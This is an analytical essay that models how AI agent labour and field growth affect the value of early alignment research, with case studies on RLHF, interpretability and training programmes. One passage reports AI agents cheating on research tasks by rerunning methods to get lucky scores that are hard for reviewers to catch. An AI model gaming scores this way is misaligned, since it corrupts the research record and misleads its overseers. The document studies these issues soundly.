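About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Counting each agent as a researcher would give Anthropic 50 times as many researchers as McAleese's whole technical list. Yet Anthropic's risk report from the same month, which Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) covered, put the company's research at less than twice the speed it would have had without AI. If research speed is proportional to labour, the agents together contributed less than the human staff.

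OpenAI's research organisation gets 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. A workday here is eight hours, so this amounts to about one agent per person, running round the clock. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully still needed a person to step in at least once.

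Anthropic reports that Claude now "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. This is a very fast change in how people work, but the figure doesn't measure output, and Anthropic found no area in which Claude works fully autonomously.

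To put agents into a projection of effort, we need their net contribution:

researcher-year equivalents = agent-years × useful output compared with a person's − human years spent directing and checking

Suppose 100 agents run for a year, each produces a tenth as much useful work as a person would, and people spend a total of four years instructing them and reviewing their work. The net gain is six researcher-years. Ten times as many agents would not necessarily raise the gain to 60, since the work also needs computing power, judgement and checking.

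Computing power limits how many experiments agents can run. In one sample week in July, safety received about 6 per cent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12 per cent of the part used for AI-driven work. Moving all of the AI-driven work to safety would multiply safety's share of that part by only about eight, so a 43-fold surge would also need much more computing power, or much better use of it. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic itself warns that computing power is an imperfect measure of safety effort, because some safety research takes a lot of time and few chips. The price of an agent can also mislead, because it may cover only the use of the AI model and leave out the chip that the agent needs for its experiments. This was true of the price of about $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid for an agent. They paid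 $150 an hour for a human researcher, which would buy 37 agent-hours at that price.

A shortage of *judgement* can leave thousands of agents working on the wrong question. High-level planning is still a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents write. Copies of one model also tend to have the same ideas. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 98 per cent of the methods for reducing sycophancy used one published technique, so the hundredth agent added much less than a hundredth independent researcher would have. As some evidence on the other side, 30 runs that started from human proposals did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. But people had already chosen the faults and benchmarks for all 60 runs, and the agents could read the same literature.

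*Checking* may be the tightest limit in alignment. At Anthropic, human review has become the bottleneck because Claude produces code faster than people can review it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. With ordinary software, a missed error often shows up when the program fails. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that alignment researchers cannot rely on this, because the failure that reveals a mistake might be the release of a dangerous system. They also expect agents' errors to be harder to find than human ones. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, which leaves the mistakes that people tend to miss. Agents built on the same model are also likely to make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are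 right.

These errors can occur even when the agent doesn't want to sabotage the research. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in most of those the agent had rerun the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. They could catch the cheating partly because the agents were not trying hard to hide it. A false result that passes review adds nothing to the research stock, and it can make the stock less useful when other researchers build on that result.

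### Could a year's progress fit into a day?

The most extreme claim about AI labour is that one day of future research could achieve what now takes a year. The blog post *Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress* mentions this as a reason why today's work on practical methods might not matter much. For a field of 604 people, it would mean about 220,000 researcher-years of effort per year.

Trial and error against a benchmark may already be approaching that speed for a single researcher. The agents in the August study tested about 150 methods for a fault in two days. A person testing one a week would take almost three years. But many of the methods were variations on one another, and the whole field makes much more progress in a year than one person does by trial and error.

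Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, limits how much the field as a whole can speed up. When only part of a job gets faster, the whole job still takes at least as long as the other parts. If agents did 90 per cent of the work instantly and people did the remainder at their present pace, a year's progress would still take more than five weeks. At 99 per cent, it would take nearly four days. For it to take one day, human judgement, checking and waiting for experiments would together have to take less than 0.3 per cent of the time the whole job takes now. OpenAI's agents are far from that, because they still need help with most of the half-day tasks they complete. And if a fault appears only after an AI system has worked for three days, testing for that fault will take at least three days.

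The post's author also makes exceptions, because good benchmarks require deep understanding and philosophical thought, which may be hard to automate, and because practical work today can teach researchers what a good benchmark should measure. The post's claim is plausible for improving a score that everyone trusts, but nothing published in 2026 supports it for alignment research as a whole.

A projection should therefore treat the two kinds of work separately. In the illustration, suppose that half of the stock and half of each year's effort is work with a trustworthy score. In the last year, agents multiply the effort on scored work by 50 and the effort on other work by only one and a half. That year then accounts for 91 per cent of all the scored work ever done but only 24 per cent of the rest, so the t′ argument would be right about the scored work but badly wrong about the rest.

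The surge may also be short. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, expects AI capabilities to improve much faster within a year or two as AI begins to automate AI research. He gives his reasons in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026). If he is right, the agents that speed up alignment research will also bring the deadline closer. A tenfold surge that lasts only the final three months raises the illustration's stock to about 11,700, a little over half of what it would reach if the surge lasted a full year.

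Early signs of such a surge would include agents finishing long research tasks without human help, and judges like those in the Kirgis study starting to accept the agents' papers. Another would be a broad, widely used benchmark of AI safety research, which frmsaul says does not yet exist. Growth in the number of agents would be a poor sign. The most useful figure would be the hours people spend checking each result that other researchers go on to use. If that falls while agents take on harder questions, AI labour is adding to the research stock.

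## Calculating what is left of a month's lead

Steady recruitment and a late surge of AI labour lead to very different amounts of research by the deadline. To calculate how much of an early lead remains in either case, we need a rule for how later growth affects earlier work. Cotton-Barratt's 2015 report contains two such rules. He asked whether AI safety researchers should prepare for AI that arrives within twenty years or in the five decades after that. Nearly everyone he knew of thought the later period much more likely, but a problem that comes later also receives more work before the deadline.

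### Two models from 2015

Both of his models assume *logarithmic returns*, meaning that each doubling of the total work on a problem adds the same amount to the chance of solving it. This assumption reflects ignorance about how hard the problem is. If we have no idea whether it needs 100 researcher-years or 100,000, going from 100 to 200 is about as likely to solve it as going from 10,000 to 20,000. One more researcher-year therefore adds about a hundredth as much to the chance of a solution in a field that has already done 10,000 researcher-years of work as in one that has done 100.

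In the first model, all growth is independent. A marginal unit of work is then worth

value = n ÷ r

where r is the total amount of work the problem will receive before the deadline, and n is the relevance of work done now, which is low if nobody can yet see what the problem will look like. With n set to 1, this is the share at the deadline.

In the second model, all growth is induced and exponential, so a 1 per cent boost to the work done so far remains 1 per cent. Under logarithmic returns, an extra 1 per cent adds the same amount to the chance of success whatever the size of the total, so the boost is worth the same whenever the deadline comes. An extra researcher-year is worth more when people have done less work before it, because it is a bigger percentage of the total.

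Cotton-Barratt collected estimates for both models from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. He got eight estimates of the first ratio after a discussion, and five of each of the other ratios without any discussion.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of early AI to probability of later AI | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of today's work for early AI to its relevance for later AI | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
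| Total work before later AI to total work before early AI | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Work done so far for later AI to work done so far for early AI | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

For the first model, he multiplied the first three medians:

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

Extra work for early AI is then about three times as valuable as extra work for later AI, although early AI is much less likely. For the second, he multiplied the probability by the ratio of past work:

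0.22 × 3 = 0.66

This makes work for later AI about 1.5 times as valuable as work for early AI. So which is more valuable depends on whether the field's growth is independent or induced.

The estimates behind the medians vary widely. Using the lowest estimate of total work instead of the median lowers the first result from 3.3 to about 0.5, and using the highest raises it to about 10. Cotton-Barratt says that switching from one colleague's estimates to another's might reverse the conclusion. The estimates are also the opinions of a few people at one institute eleven years ago, and they have held up less well than the two models.

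He ends by warning that his results depend quite a bit on the assumption of logarithmic returns. A quick calculation, not in his report, supports this. If the chance of success rose with the square root of the total work, the ratio of 10 would enter the first model as √10, or about 3.2, and the threefold advantage of early AI would disappear. The second model would favour later AI by nearly five to one. A 1 per cent boost would also be worth more in a bigger field, so its value would depend on the deadline after all.

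We can calculate how many days ahead the field is without knowing how much each doubling improves its chance of success, but we still need to know how much of the growth is independent.

### One formula for the cases in between

The formula derived here covers the whole range between Cotton-Barratt's two models. It is an original calculation, not a published result, but it starts from an equation that economists have used for thirty years to describe how research produces new ideas. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call it the Jones law of motion, after the economist Charles Jones. Applied to alignment research, it becomes

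dS/dt = E^λ × S^φ

S is the research stock, dS/dt is the speed at which the stock grows, and E is the effort rate.

The *crowding exponent*, λ (lambda), measures how much progress increases when more research effort is applied at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling progress takes four times as many researchers, because people duplicate each other's work or wait for the same results.

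The exponent φ (phi) measures how past knowledge affects the productivity of new work. It is positive if earlier results serve as tools for later ones, negative if earlier researchers have used up the easy problems, and zero if the two effects balance.

A second equation describes effort:

E = A × e^(xt) × S^σ

The constant A sets the size of the field at the start, and t is time in years. The continuously compounded rate of independent growth is x, so growth of 21 per cent a year means x = ln 1.21, or 0.19. The exponent σ (sigma) is the strength of induced growth. If σ is 0, the stock has no influence on recruitment or funding, as in Cotton-Barratt's first model. If σ is 1, doubling the stock doubles the effort. His second model corresponds to σ = 1 and x = 0, with λ = 1 and φ = 0.

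Putting the second equation into the first gives

dS/dt = A^λ × e^(λxt) × S^(φ + λσ)

The speed of progress is now the product of two factors, one that depends only on the date and one that depends only on the stock. Below, p stands for φ + λσ.

Suppose an early result adds a small amount to the stock. The addition doesn't stay the same size, because a bigger stock changes both productivity and recruitment. By time T it has changed in proportion to S^p:

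addition at T = addition at the start × (stock at T ÷ stock at the start)^p

If p is 0, the addition keeps its size in absolute terms. If p is 1, it keeps its size as a percentage of the stock. The speed of the whole field changes by the same factor, but independent growth speeds it up as well:

speed at T = speed at the start × e^(λxT) × (stock at T ÷ stock at the start)^p

A lead in time is the addition divided by the speed at which the field could reproduce it. When we divide the first line by the second, the factor containing p cancels and leaves

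surviving lead = initial lead × e^(−λxT)

This approximation is accurate when the lead is much shorter than the field's doubling time. For a month's lead in a field growing at 21 per cent a year, the error is below 1 per cent.

### Why past knowledge drops out

φ cancels out because it changes the field's speed and the early result's effect on the stock by the same factor. Suppose better tools double everybody's productivity over five years. The field can then reproduce any given result in half the time. But the early result also brought those tools forward, so by then it has led to further results, and its total effect on the stock has doubled too. The field has twice as much to reproduce and works twice as fast, so catching up takes the same number of days. If problems get harder instead, the early result's effect shrinks in proportion to the field's speed, and the lead in days again stays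 the same.

Two cyclists on the same road show why. One is thirty minutes ahead of the other. A steep hill slows them both at the same place, so the distance between them changes, but the second still passes every village thirty minutes after the first. A tailwind that starts at noon speeds them both up at the same moment, wherever they are, so from then on the second cyclist needs less than thirty minutes to cover the distance between them.

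The leading cyclist is the field with the early result, and the other is the same field without it. Difficulty, tools and recruitment that depends on past work are part of the road, because the field meets them when it reaches a certain size or level of knowledge. Independent growth is the wind, which affects both cyclists at the same time. If governments start paying for alignment research in 2029 because AI has become more capable, they will do so whether or not somebody had a good idea in 2025.

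A lead therefore doesn't shrink when growth depends only on the field's own size, even if the field later levels off. Suppose recruitment slows once the field has reached most of the people who might join it. With the early result, the field levels off thirty days sooner and stays thirty days ahead afterward. The early result's percentage effect on the stock does shrink then, because the field no longer grows in proportion to its past work, but the lead is still thirty days.

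If the field stops growing for an outside reason, the lead stops shrinking. Suppose growth of 21 per cent a year ends after two years because donors lose interest. A 30-day lead will have shrunk to about 20 days by then, and it will stay at about 20 days however much later the deadline comes.

Self-reinforcing growth cannot lengthen a lead either, even when it is strong enough to keep raising the growth rate. This is the hyperbolic case that a commenter raised in the argument about accelerating AI progress. The last milestones come in quick succession, but the field still passes each one thirty days sooner. A lead lengthens only if independent effort falls. If a large funder withdraws and effort halves, a field with λ = 1 needs sixty days to do what used to take thirty.

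### Getting from a head count to x

A head count measures total growth, but the formula uses only the independent part. Algebra can recover that part from the total if the field is on a *steady growth path*, where effort and stock each grow by a constant percentage a year. A field with independent growth from outside can settle on such a path only if φ + λσ is below 1.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains this threshold for research on AI itself. It draws each way a technology speeds up its own improvement as a loop. A loop's strength is the product of the elasticities along it, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. The paper then adds up the strengths of the loops. Alignment research has two loops in the equations above. One runs directly from past knowledge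 to new knowledge and has strength φ. The other runs from past knowledge to recruitment and then to new knowledge, and has strength σ times λ.

If the total is below 1, progress slows unless outside effort keeps growing. If it is exactly 1, progress is exponential without any outside help, and above 1 it accelerates by itself. Cunningham and colleagues think AI research is still below 1. In their model, reaching that threshold would require research productivity to rise by at least 15 per cent for each one-point gain in an index of AI capabilities. They roughly estimate that it rises by 9 per cent, though they think this figure has been increasing.

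A field can grow by a constant percentage purely because of its own past work only if its total is exactly 1. Economists call this a knife-edge, because the slightest change in recruitment or in the difficulty of the problems would make growth speed up or die away. This is a reason to treat Cotton-Barratt's second model as a limit that a field might approach rather than a likely description of one.

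On a steady growth path, if effort grows at a continuous rate g, the independent part is

x = g × (1 − σ × λ ÷ (1 − φ))

Economists call λ ÷ (1 − φ) the returns to research effort. Erdil and colleagues show that, in steady growth, it equals the growth rate of output divided by the growth rate of input. If we count the stock in researcher-years, as the earlier examples did, λ is 1, φ is 0 and the returns to effort are also 1. The induced share of growth is then σ. If half of a 21 per cent growth rate is induced, x is about 0.095, and a 30-day lead shrinks to 19 days after five years.

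So the formula for the lead doesn't include φ, but we need φ to calculate x from σ, and published values of it differ enormously. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues for the whole American economy between 1930 and 2015. That estimate is equivalent to a φ of −2.1 in the notation used here if λ is 1, which means that new ideas became much harder to find as technology advanced. By contrast, *Spillovers in the production of knowledge* (Neves and Sequeira, 2018) pooled many studies and found an average effect of past knowledge just below 1.

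Suppose σ is 0.5, λ is 1 and effort grows at 21 per cent a year. If φ is −2.1, only 16 per cent of that growth is induced, and about 13 of the lead's 30 days remain after five years. If φ is 0.5, all of the growth is induced and the full 30 days remain. Some of the disagreement about φ comes from what people choose to measure, such as patents or productivity. Erdil and colleagues also warn that it may be unclear whether the equation should use a measure of efficiency, its logarithm or its exponential. There is also no agreed unit for alignment knowledge.

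A field this young may not be on its steady path. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) argues that American economic growth has run well above its long-run rate for more than fifty years, helped by rising education and a growing share of people in research. If a large economy can stay off its steady path for that long, a field that had a few dozen people fifteen years ago is probably off its own. The formula for the surviving lead still works off the path, because it needs only the independent growth between the early result and the deadline. Estimating that growth directly, by asking why people joined and why funders paid, is safer than calculating it from σ and φ.

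### A thirty-day lead in numbers

If λ = 1 and all growth is independent, the surviving lead is 30 days divided by the factor by which the field has grown. The lead therefore halves each time effort doubles, which takes about 3.6 years at 21 per cent annual growth and two years at 40 per cent.

| Growth in effort per year | Left after 2 years | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
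| 21% | 20 days | 12 days | 4 days |
| 26% | 19 days | 9 days | 3 days |
| 40% | 15 days | 6 days | 1 day |
| 50% | 13 days | 4 days | half a day |

The first row uses McAleese's fitted rate, the second uses the rate between his two counts, and the last two allow for people he missed. The choice of rate hardly matters for a deadline two years away, since even the fastest growth leaves nearly two weeks of the month's lead. After ten years, the slowest growth leaves over eight times as much as the fastest.

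How much of the lead survives also depends on whose growth we measure. Erdil and colleagues discuss this problem for computer chess, where the research input could be the people who work on leading chess programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. They note that when a field is new, the narrow group can grow much faster because it starts from a smaller base. For a lead in alignment, the relevant group is everyone who could have produced the same result. If that includes many machine-learning researchers who have never called their work alignment, the group was larger at the start than the head count suggests. It may then grow more slowly, leaving more of the lead than the table shows.

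All the figures in the table also assume no crowding. With crowding, later researchers get in each other's way and take longer to catch up, so more of the lead remains.

| Crowding exponent λ | Left after 5 years at 21% | Left after 5 years at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 days | 6 days |
| 0.75 | 15 days | 8 days |
| 0.5 | 19 days | 13 days |
| 0.2 | 25 days | 21 days |

The lowest value comes from Sequeira and Neves (2020), *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, a second pooled analysis by the same two economists. They found an average crowding exponent of around 0.2, which would mean that a field has to become 32 times as large to double its speed. Estimates tend to be higher when researchers measure the input in labour, as a head count does, and the analysis also found signs of publication bias. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses 0.75, again following Bloom and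 colleagues.

These estimates describe economies and industries, and even there the data are poor. Erdil and colleagues report that, in many practical cases, no measure of research effort explains progress significantly better than leaving effort out of the equation, which amounts to setting λ to zero. A more plausible explanation is that people measure research effort badly, since λ = 0 would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing and no lead ever shrinks. For alignment, λ = 1 is best treated as the case in which a lead erodes fastest, and a value between 0.5 and 1 seems reasonable for human researchers. It may be lower for AI agents, since copies of one model tend to try the same ideas.

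At the other extreme, if all the growth is induced, the full 30-day lead remains at any growth rate. A month's work for the 604 researchers on McAleese's list is about 50 researcher-years. After five years of induced growth at 21 per cent, the lead has grown to about 131 researcher-years, which is a month's work for the larger field.

### What share of the work is left

The number of days depends on how fast the field is moving on the last day, so it is a poor measure of the total amount of research done. The share at the deadline depends on that total, and under logarithmic returns it determines how much the early result adds to the chance of success.

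In the illustration based on McAleese's list, the stock at the start is about 3,170 researcher-years. A contribution of 50 researcher-years is 1.6 per cent of that. If growth is independent, the same contribution is 0.6 per cent of the 8,200 researcher-years at the deadline five years later.

| Path over five years | Surviving lead | Share at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| All growth induced, 21% a year | 30 days | 1.6% |
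| Independent growth stops after two years | 20 days | 0.7% |
| Independent growth of 21% a year | 12 days | 0.6% |
| The same, with tenfold effort in the last year | 28 hours | 0.24% |
| The same, with 43-fold effort in the last year | 6.5 hours | 0.07% |

The tenfold surge cuts the lead to a tenth of what it would have been, but cuts the share only from 0.6 to 0.24 per cent. This is because the field is moving ten times as fast at the deadline, while most of the work it did in the first four years is still part of the stock. The 28-hour lead alone makes the early work look almost worthless, but the share alone doesn't show how quickly the larger field could have made up for its absence.

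Suppose each doubling of the stock adds five percentage points (an invented figure) to the chance that advanced AI goes well. The early result then adds 0.11 percentage points if growth is induced, 0.04 if it is independent, and under 0.02 if the tenfold surge happens.

In an earlier illustration, agents speed up work with a trustworthy score far more than other work. A month's lead on scored work would then shrink to less than six hours by the deadline, while a month's lead on other work would still be worth nearly eight days. Anyone who expects such a surge should therefore consider the kind of work a lead is in before its length.

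### When nobody knows the deadline

So far the deadline has been a fixed date. When the date is uncertain, putting the average of the possible dates into the formula gives the wrong answer, because a lead loses days fastest early on. At 21 per cent a year, a 30-day lead loses about ten days in the first two years of a ten-year wait and only about seven in the last five.

Suppose the deadline is equally likely to come in 2, 5 or 10 years, all growth is independent and λ is 1. The surviving fractions are 0.68, 0.39 and 0.15, which average 0.41, or about 12 days of the original 30. We should average the fractions because each is what would be left if that deadline came. Applying the formula to the average date, 5.7 years away, would instead give 0.34, or about 10 days.

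The mistake gets worse as the possible dates spread out. The reader who replied to Ord in 2014 imagined that AI might arrive in either 10 years or 50. With equal odds and 21 per cent growth, the expected surviving lead is a little over two days, nearly all of it from the ten-year case. Using the average date, 30 years away, would give less than three hours. Growth could not realistically continue at that rate for 50 years, because the field would have more than eight million researchers. If growth slowed for outside reasons, the 50-year case would contribute slightly more.

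The same rule applies to the growth rate, which is also uncertain. If 21 and 40 per cent are equally likely, the expected lead after ten years is 2.7 days, whereas growth at the average rate of 30.5 per cent would leave only 2.1. A lead of 2.7 days is what steady growth of 27 per cent would leave, and this equivalent rate gets closer to 21 per cent as the deadline moves further away. After a long time, almost nothing is left if growth is 40 per cent, so the average comes almost entirely from the 21 per cent case. Weitzman (1998) found the same pattern for interest rates in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*.

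These averages assume that the field's growth does not depend on the deadline, which may well be false. If AI arrives in two years, it will have improved very quickly, and that could bring many more people into alignment. Suppose the field doubles every year in the two-year case and grows at 21 per cent a year in the others. The surviving fraction for the two-year deadline then drops from 0.68 to 0.25, and the average over the three dates from 0.41 to 0.26. Ignoring the link between growth and deadline therefore causes a larger error than using the average date, and in the opposite direction. An estimate should pair each deadline with the growth that would probably come with it.

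Averaging also treats a day's lead as equally valuable at every deadline. That is correct for the chance of success on a steady growth path with logarithmic returns, because the field adds the same percentage to its stock each day (about 0.05 per cent at 21 per cent annual growth). But success may be worth more on some dates than on others. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?*, a Forethought research note, gives two sets of estimates in its Effective Altruism Forum version of how good the future would be if AI does not take over. In one set, that future is 29 per cent more valuable if AI research becomes fully automated in 2035 than in 2027, and in the other it is 54 per cent more valuable.

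Both sets rely heavily on guesses about coups, wars and the values of whoever ends up in power, but their effect here is small. If the ten-year deadline counts 1.4 times as much as the other two, the average surviving fraction falls from 0.41 to 0.38.

### Do early workers only take the easy problems?

The formula can also settle the argument over whether someone who works sooner does a larger fraction of the total. An anonymous commenter on the Global Priorities Project's cross-post of Ord's essay answered the reader who made that claim. The commenter replied that an early researcher also takes "the low-hanging fruit", so everyone after her has harder problems and achieves less, and concluded that the two effects "should cancel out".

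If λ is 1 and growth is independent, they cancel exactly, and it makes no difference how quickly the problems get harder. Take the case φ = −1, in which a researcher-year adds half as much once the stock has doubled. The equation is then

dS/dt = E ÷ S

and its solution, for a field that starts from nothing, is

S² ÷ 2 = total researcher-years worked

The right-hand side contains only the total number of researcher-years. An extra researcher-year adds one to that total whether it comes at the beginning, when each year produces a lot, or at the end, when each produces little. Changing φ affects only the left-hand side. The commenter's objection is therefore correct for a known deadline, however steeply the difficulty rises.

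With crowding, the effects no longer cancel exactly, because a researcher in a small field is less likely to duplicate someone else's current work. If λ is 0.5 and the field grows at 21 per cent a year for five years, a researcher-year at the start adds 1.6 times as much to the final stock as one at the deadline. If λ is 0.2, it adds 2.1 times as much. The reader was therefore partly right, though neither of them mentioned crowding as the reason.

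The commenter mentioned another exception. If the amount of safety work depends on how much people have already done, and not on time or on progress in AI generally, solving the easy problems sooner moves the whole field forward. This matches the formula, in which a researcher-year now is worth 2.6 researcher-years at a deadline five years away if λ = 1, φ = 0 and all growth is induced, at 21 per cent a year. The commenter thought the exception might apply to a technology such as cultured meat but not to AI safety research, and gave no evidence for either claim.

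## Judging whether early alignment work caused later growth

How much of an early lead survives depends on how much of the field's growth would have happened anyway. This is hard to estimate for the whole field. It is easier to estimate how much later research happened because of one contribution, such as a paper or a training programme.

### A procedure for one contribution

The first step in judging whether early work caused later growth is to list the people who entered the field and the month each of them started. Anyone can check such a list, unlike the claim that a paper "created a lot of interest". The next step is to find out whose code, method or problem each person used in their first piece of work. The last is to look for anything else that might have drawn them in at the time, such as a job offer, a new product or a frightening news story.

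The hardest step is estimating when another group would have produced the same result. One clue is who would have funded it. If a company needed the result to sell a product, a substitute would probably have come soon. Companies have little reason to fund results that matter only for systems far more powerful than today's, partly because competitors would benefit just as much, so a substitute for one of those could take far longer.

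The answers go into a simple product:

induced researcher-years = people who entered × share who entered because of the contribution × years by which it brought their entry forward

In a hypothetical example, forty researchers take up a topic soon after a paper appears. Thirty would have done so anyway. The other ten would have started two years later, when another group would have published much the same paper. The paper therefore added 20 researcher-years of work. The early result in the opening example was worth 10 researcher-years, or three days at the deadline. Adding these 20 would raise its lead to nine days. If nobody else would have written the paper in the five years before the deadline, the ten people add 50 researcher-years instead of 20, and the lead is 18 days.

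Some of the ten researchers may have left other alignment work to take up the new topic. If half of them did, the field gains only 10 researcher-years in the two-year case, and the lead is six days.

Adding up the estimates for separate contributions is also a mistake. A researcher who needed both a persuasive paper and a fellowship would have stayed away if either had been missing, so the paper and the fellowship each get full credit for her entry. The total credit can then exceed the number of people who entered. To estimate how much of the field's growth the early work induced, we have to imagine all of that work missing at once.

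### The channels and the evidence they leave

*Training* is the easiest channel to trace, because people remember who supervised them. It also compounds most clearly, since a trained researcher can train others. The evidence is a chain of supervision, in which a student of an early researcher now has students of her own. Such a chain takes years to form, so people who join shortly before the deadline will add little beyond their own work.

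Early work's effect on the field's *credibility* is harder to trace. An early result may persuade established researchers that a subject deserves their time, but few people write down why they used to ignore it. The best evidence is a dated record of a researcher declining to work on the subject, followed by a change of mind.

Shared tools and benchmarks leave a technical record. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for training AI systems on preferences, predicts a person's choices with the same equation as a 2017 paper discussed below. It came out before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's success cannot explain the reuse. Such reuse shows that later researchers relied on the earlier work, though they might have managed with something else.

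A *defined agenda* lets newcomers start on a problem without first having to define it. Later papers then use the same terms and divide the problem in the same way. But people who would have joined the field anyway also adopt its existing vocabulary, so shared terms alone don't show that the agenda caused the growth.

Demonstrating a problem can draw attention to it sooner. If a team shows that a model deceives its users, researchers and funders may respond before the fault causes harm. If the demonstration caused growth, entry into the field would rise soon afterward, mostly among people who saw it. If ordinary use would have revealed the same fault a year later, the demonstration brought that growth forward by only a year, even if it set off the kind of surge expected under the t′ argument.

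### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind made it work with the large neural networks of the time in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). The paper presented the method partly as a response to worries about AI systems whose objectives differ from ours. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A second network learned to predict these choices, and the AI system trained on the predictions. People judged less than 1 per cent of the system's interactions, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

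Without the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, another group would probably have published a substitute within a year or two. Christiano and colleagues list ten papers from 2011 to 2016 on learning from human ratings or rankings, and say their algorithm takes the same basic approach as some of them. They describe their main contribution as scaling the approach up, and say other researchers were scaling up related methods at the time. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the idea back to TAMER, in which people scored an agent's actions as it went along. A version of TAMER with deep neural networks appeared a year after the 2017 paper.

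Applying the method to language models took longer. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) recalls that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI with expensive human evaluations. Many alignment researchers agreed. A first attempt with language models in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who had just joined OpenAI, started a larger team the following year, and the team finished its first project applying the method to language models in 2019. Irving later left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team. Some members began bringing the method into OpenAI's products. When Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, Jan Leike replaced him.

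In the comments on his post, Christiano says that "RLHF was definitely going to be done sooner or later", and that others would have done it once it mattered commercially. He says the value of doing it early was letting researchers start sooner on harder projects such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge.

But he considers the most compelling argument against the work's impact to be that most of the follow-up research did not work well on GPT-3 and seems to have started working only on later models. The researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods that suited small models. He had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results on much smaller models, and says he was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. If this argument is right, much of the time gained by starting early went unused.

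One commenter doubted that anyone else would have developed RLHF soon. He wrote that by the time of ChatGPT, no other company focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system except Anthropic, which had many of the same people. Lambert's history lists two earlier systems from DeepMind, GopherCite and Sparrow. But DeepMind had employed three of the 2017 paper's authors and later hired Irving, so these systems don't show what an unconnected group would have done. Successful seeding is generally hard to evaluate because fewer independent groups remain for comparison as the original people spread.

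After ChatGPT, many more people took up RLHF. Meta and NVIDIA used it in their models, and Lambert, who has a doctorate in robotics, built an RLHF team shortly after ChatGPT's release. Much of this work makes products more useful or pleasant to talk to, so most of these people don't belong in a count of alignment researchers. The few who went on to harder alignment problems matter much more for an estimate of induced growth.

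### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to find out what happens inside a neural network. Chris Olah named the field's best-known branch, mechanistic interpretability, and arguably founded it. In articles published from 2020, he and his colleagues at OpenAI traced small groups of connected neurons, which they called circuits, in a network that recognises images. One detected cars by combining signs of windows, a car body and wheels. Olah then co-founded Anthropic, which has a large interpretability team.

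In 2026, users of the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about whether interpretability research would have happened without the AI safety community. A sceptic argued that AI companies would have done the research anyway, because their customers don't want a black box. The first person to reply said that interpretability tools can already identify some misalignment. Another reader pointed out that this didn't address the sceptic's question, which was whether the community had made the field start earlier or grow faster.

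Starting a field earlier and making it grow faster add very different amounts of research. If ten people start three years early and the field then grows as it would have anyway, the gain is 30 researcher-years. If the community's papers and fellowships instead raise the growth rate of a ten-person field from 30 to 40 per cent a year, the field has 54 people after five years instead of 37, and the gap keeps widening. These figures are hypothetical, and no published history of the field separates the two effects.

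One participant compared how often other papers cited each AI company's recent interpretability research with a rating of that company's safety practices. He expected Anthropic and Google DeepMind to come out ahead of OpenAI, with everyone else far behind, under almost any definition of interpretability. That would count somewhat against the sceptic, because if customers were the main reason for the research, other companies with plenty of customers should be doing it too. Customers also have little use for most of it. For example, a map of an AI system's neurons won't do much to help someone understand why the system rejected her loan application.

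The data are weak, however. The participant called his own search "dumb" and noted that Anthropic publishes outside the usual online archive, which affects its publication count. A company may also earn a better safety rating by publishing interpretability research. The two measures would then rise together regardless of what caused the research.

Academics were studying what individual neurons respond to before 2020, and Olah was already working on AI at Google in 2015, so similar work would probably have started within a few years anyway. Many academics have joined since, and the conference counts described earlier suggest that most recent authors of safety papers come from outside the known safety organisations. Olah's articles may have given them a method and a set of problems. But powerful language models also became available to them in the same years, which would have made the subject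 attractive in any case.

### Training programmes

Training programmes exist to bring people into the field, so their organisers can at least name those who entered. The fellowship programme MATS has the most data. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports a survey of people who attended the first four MATS programmes, between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023. Seventy-two people (46 per cent) responded. Of these, 49 per cent had jobs or internships in alignment or the related field of AI control, and another 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently.

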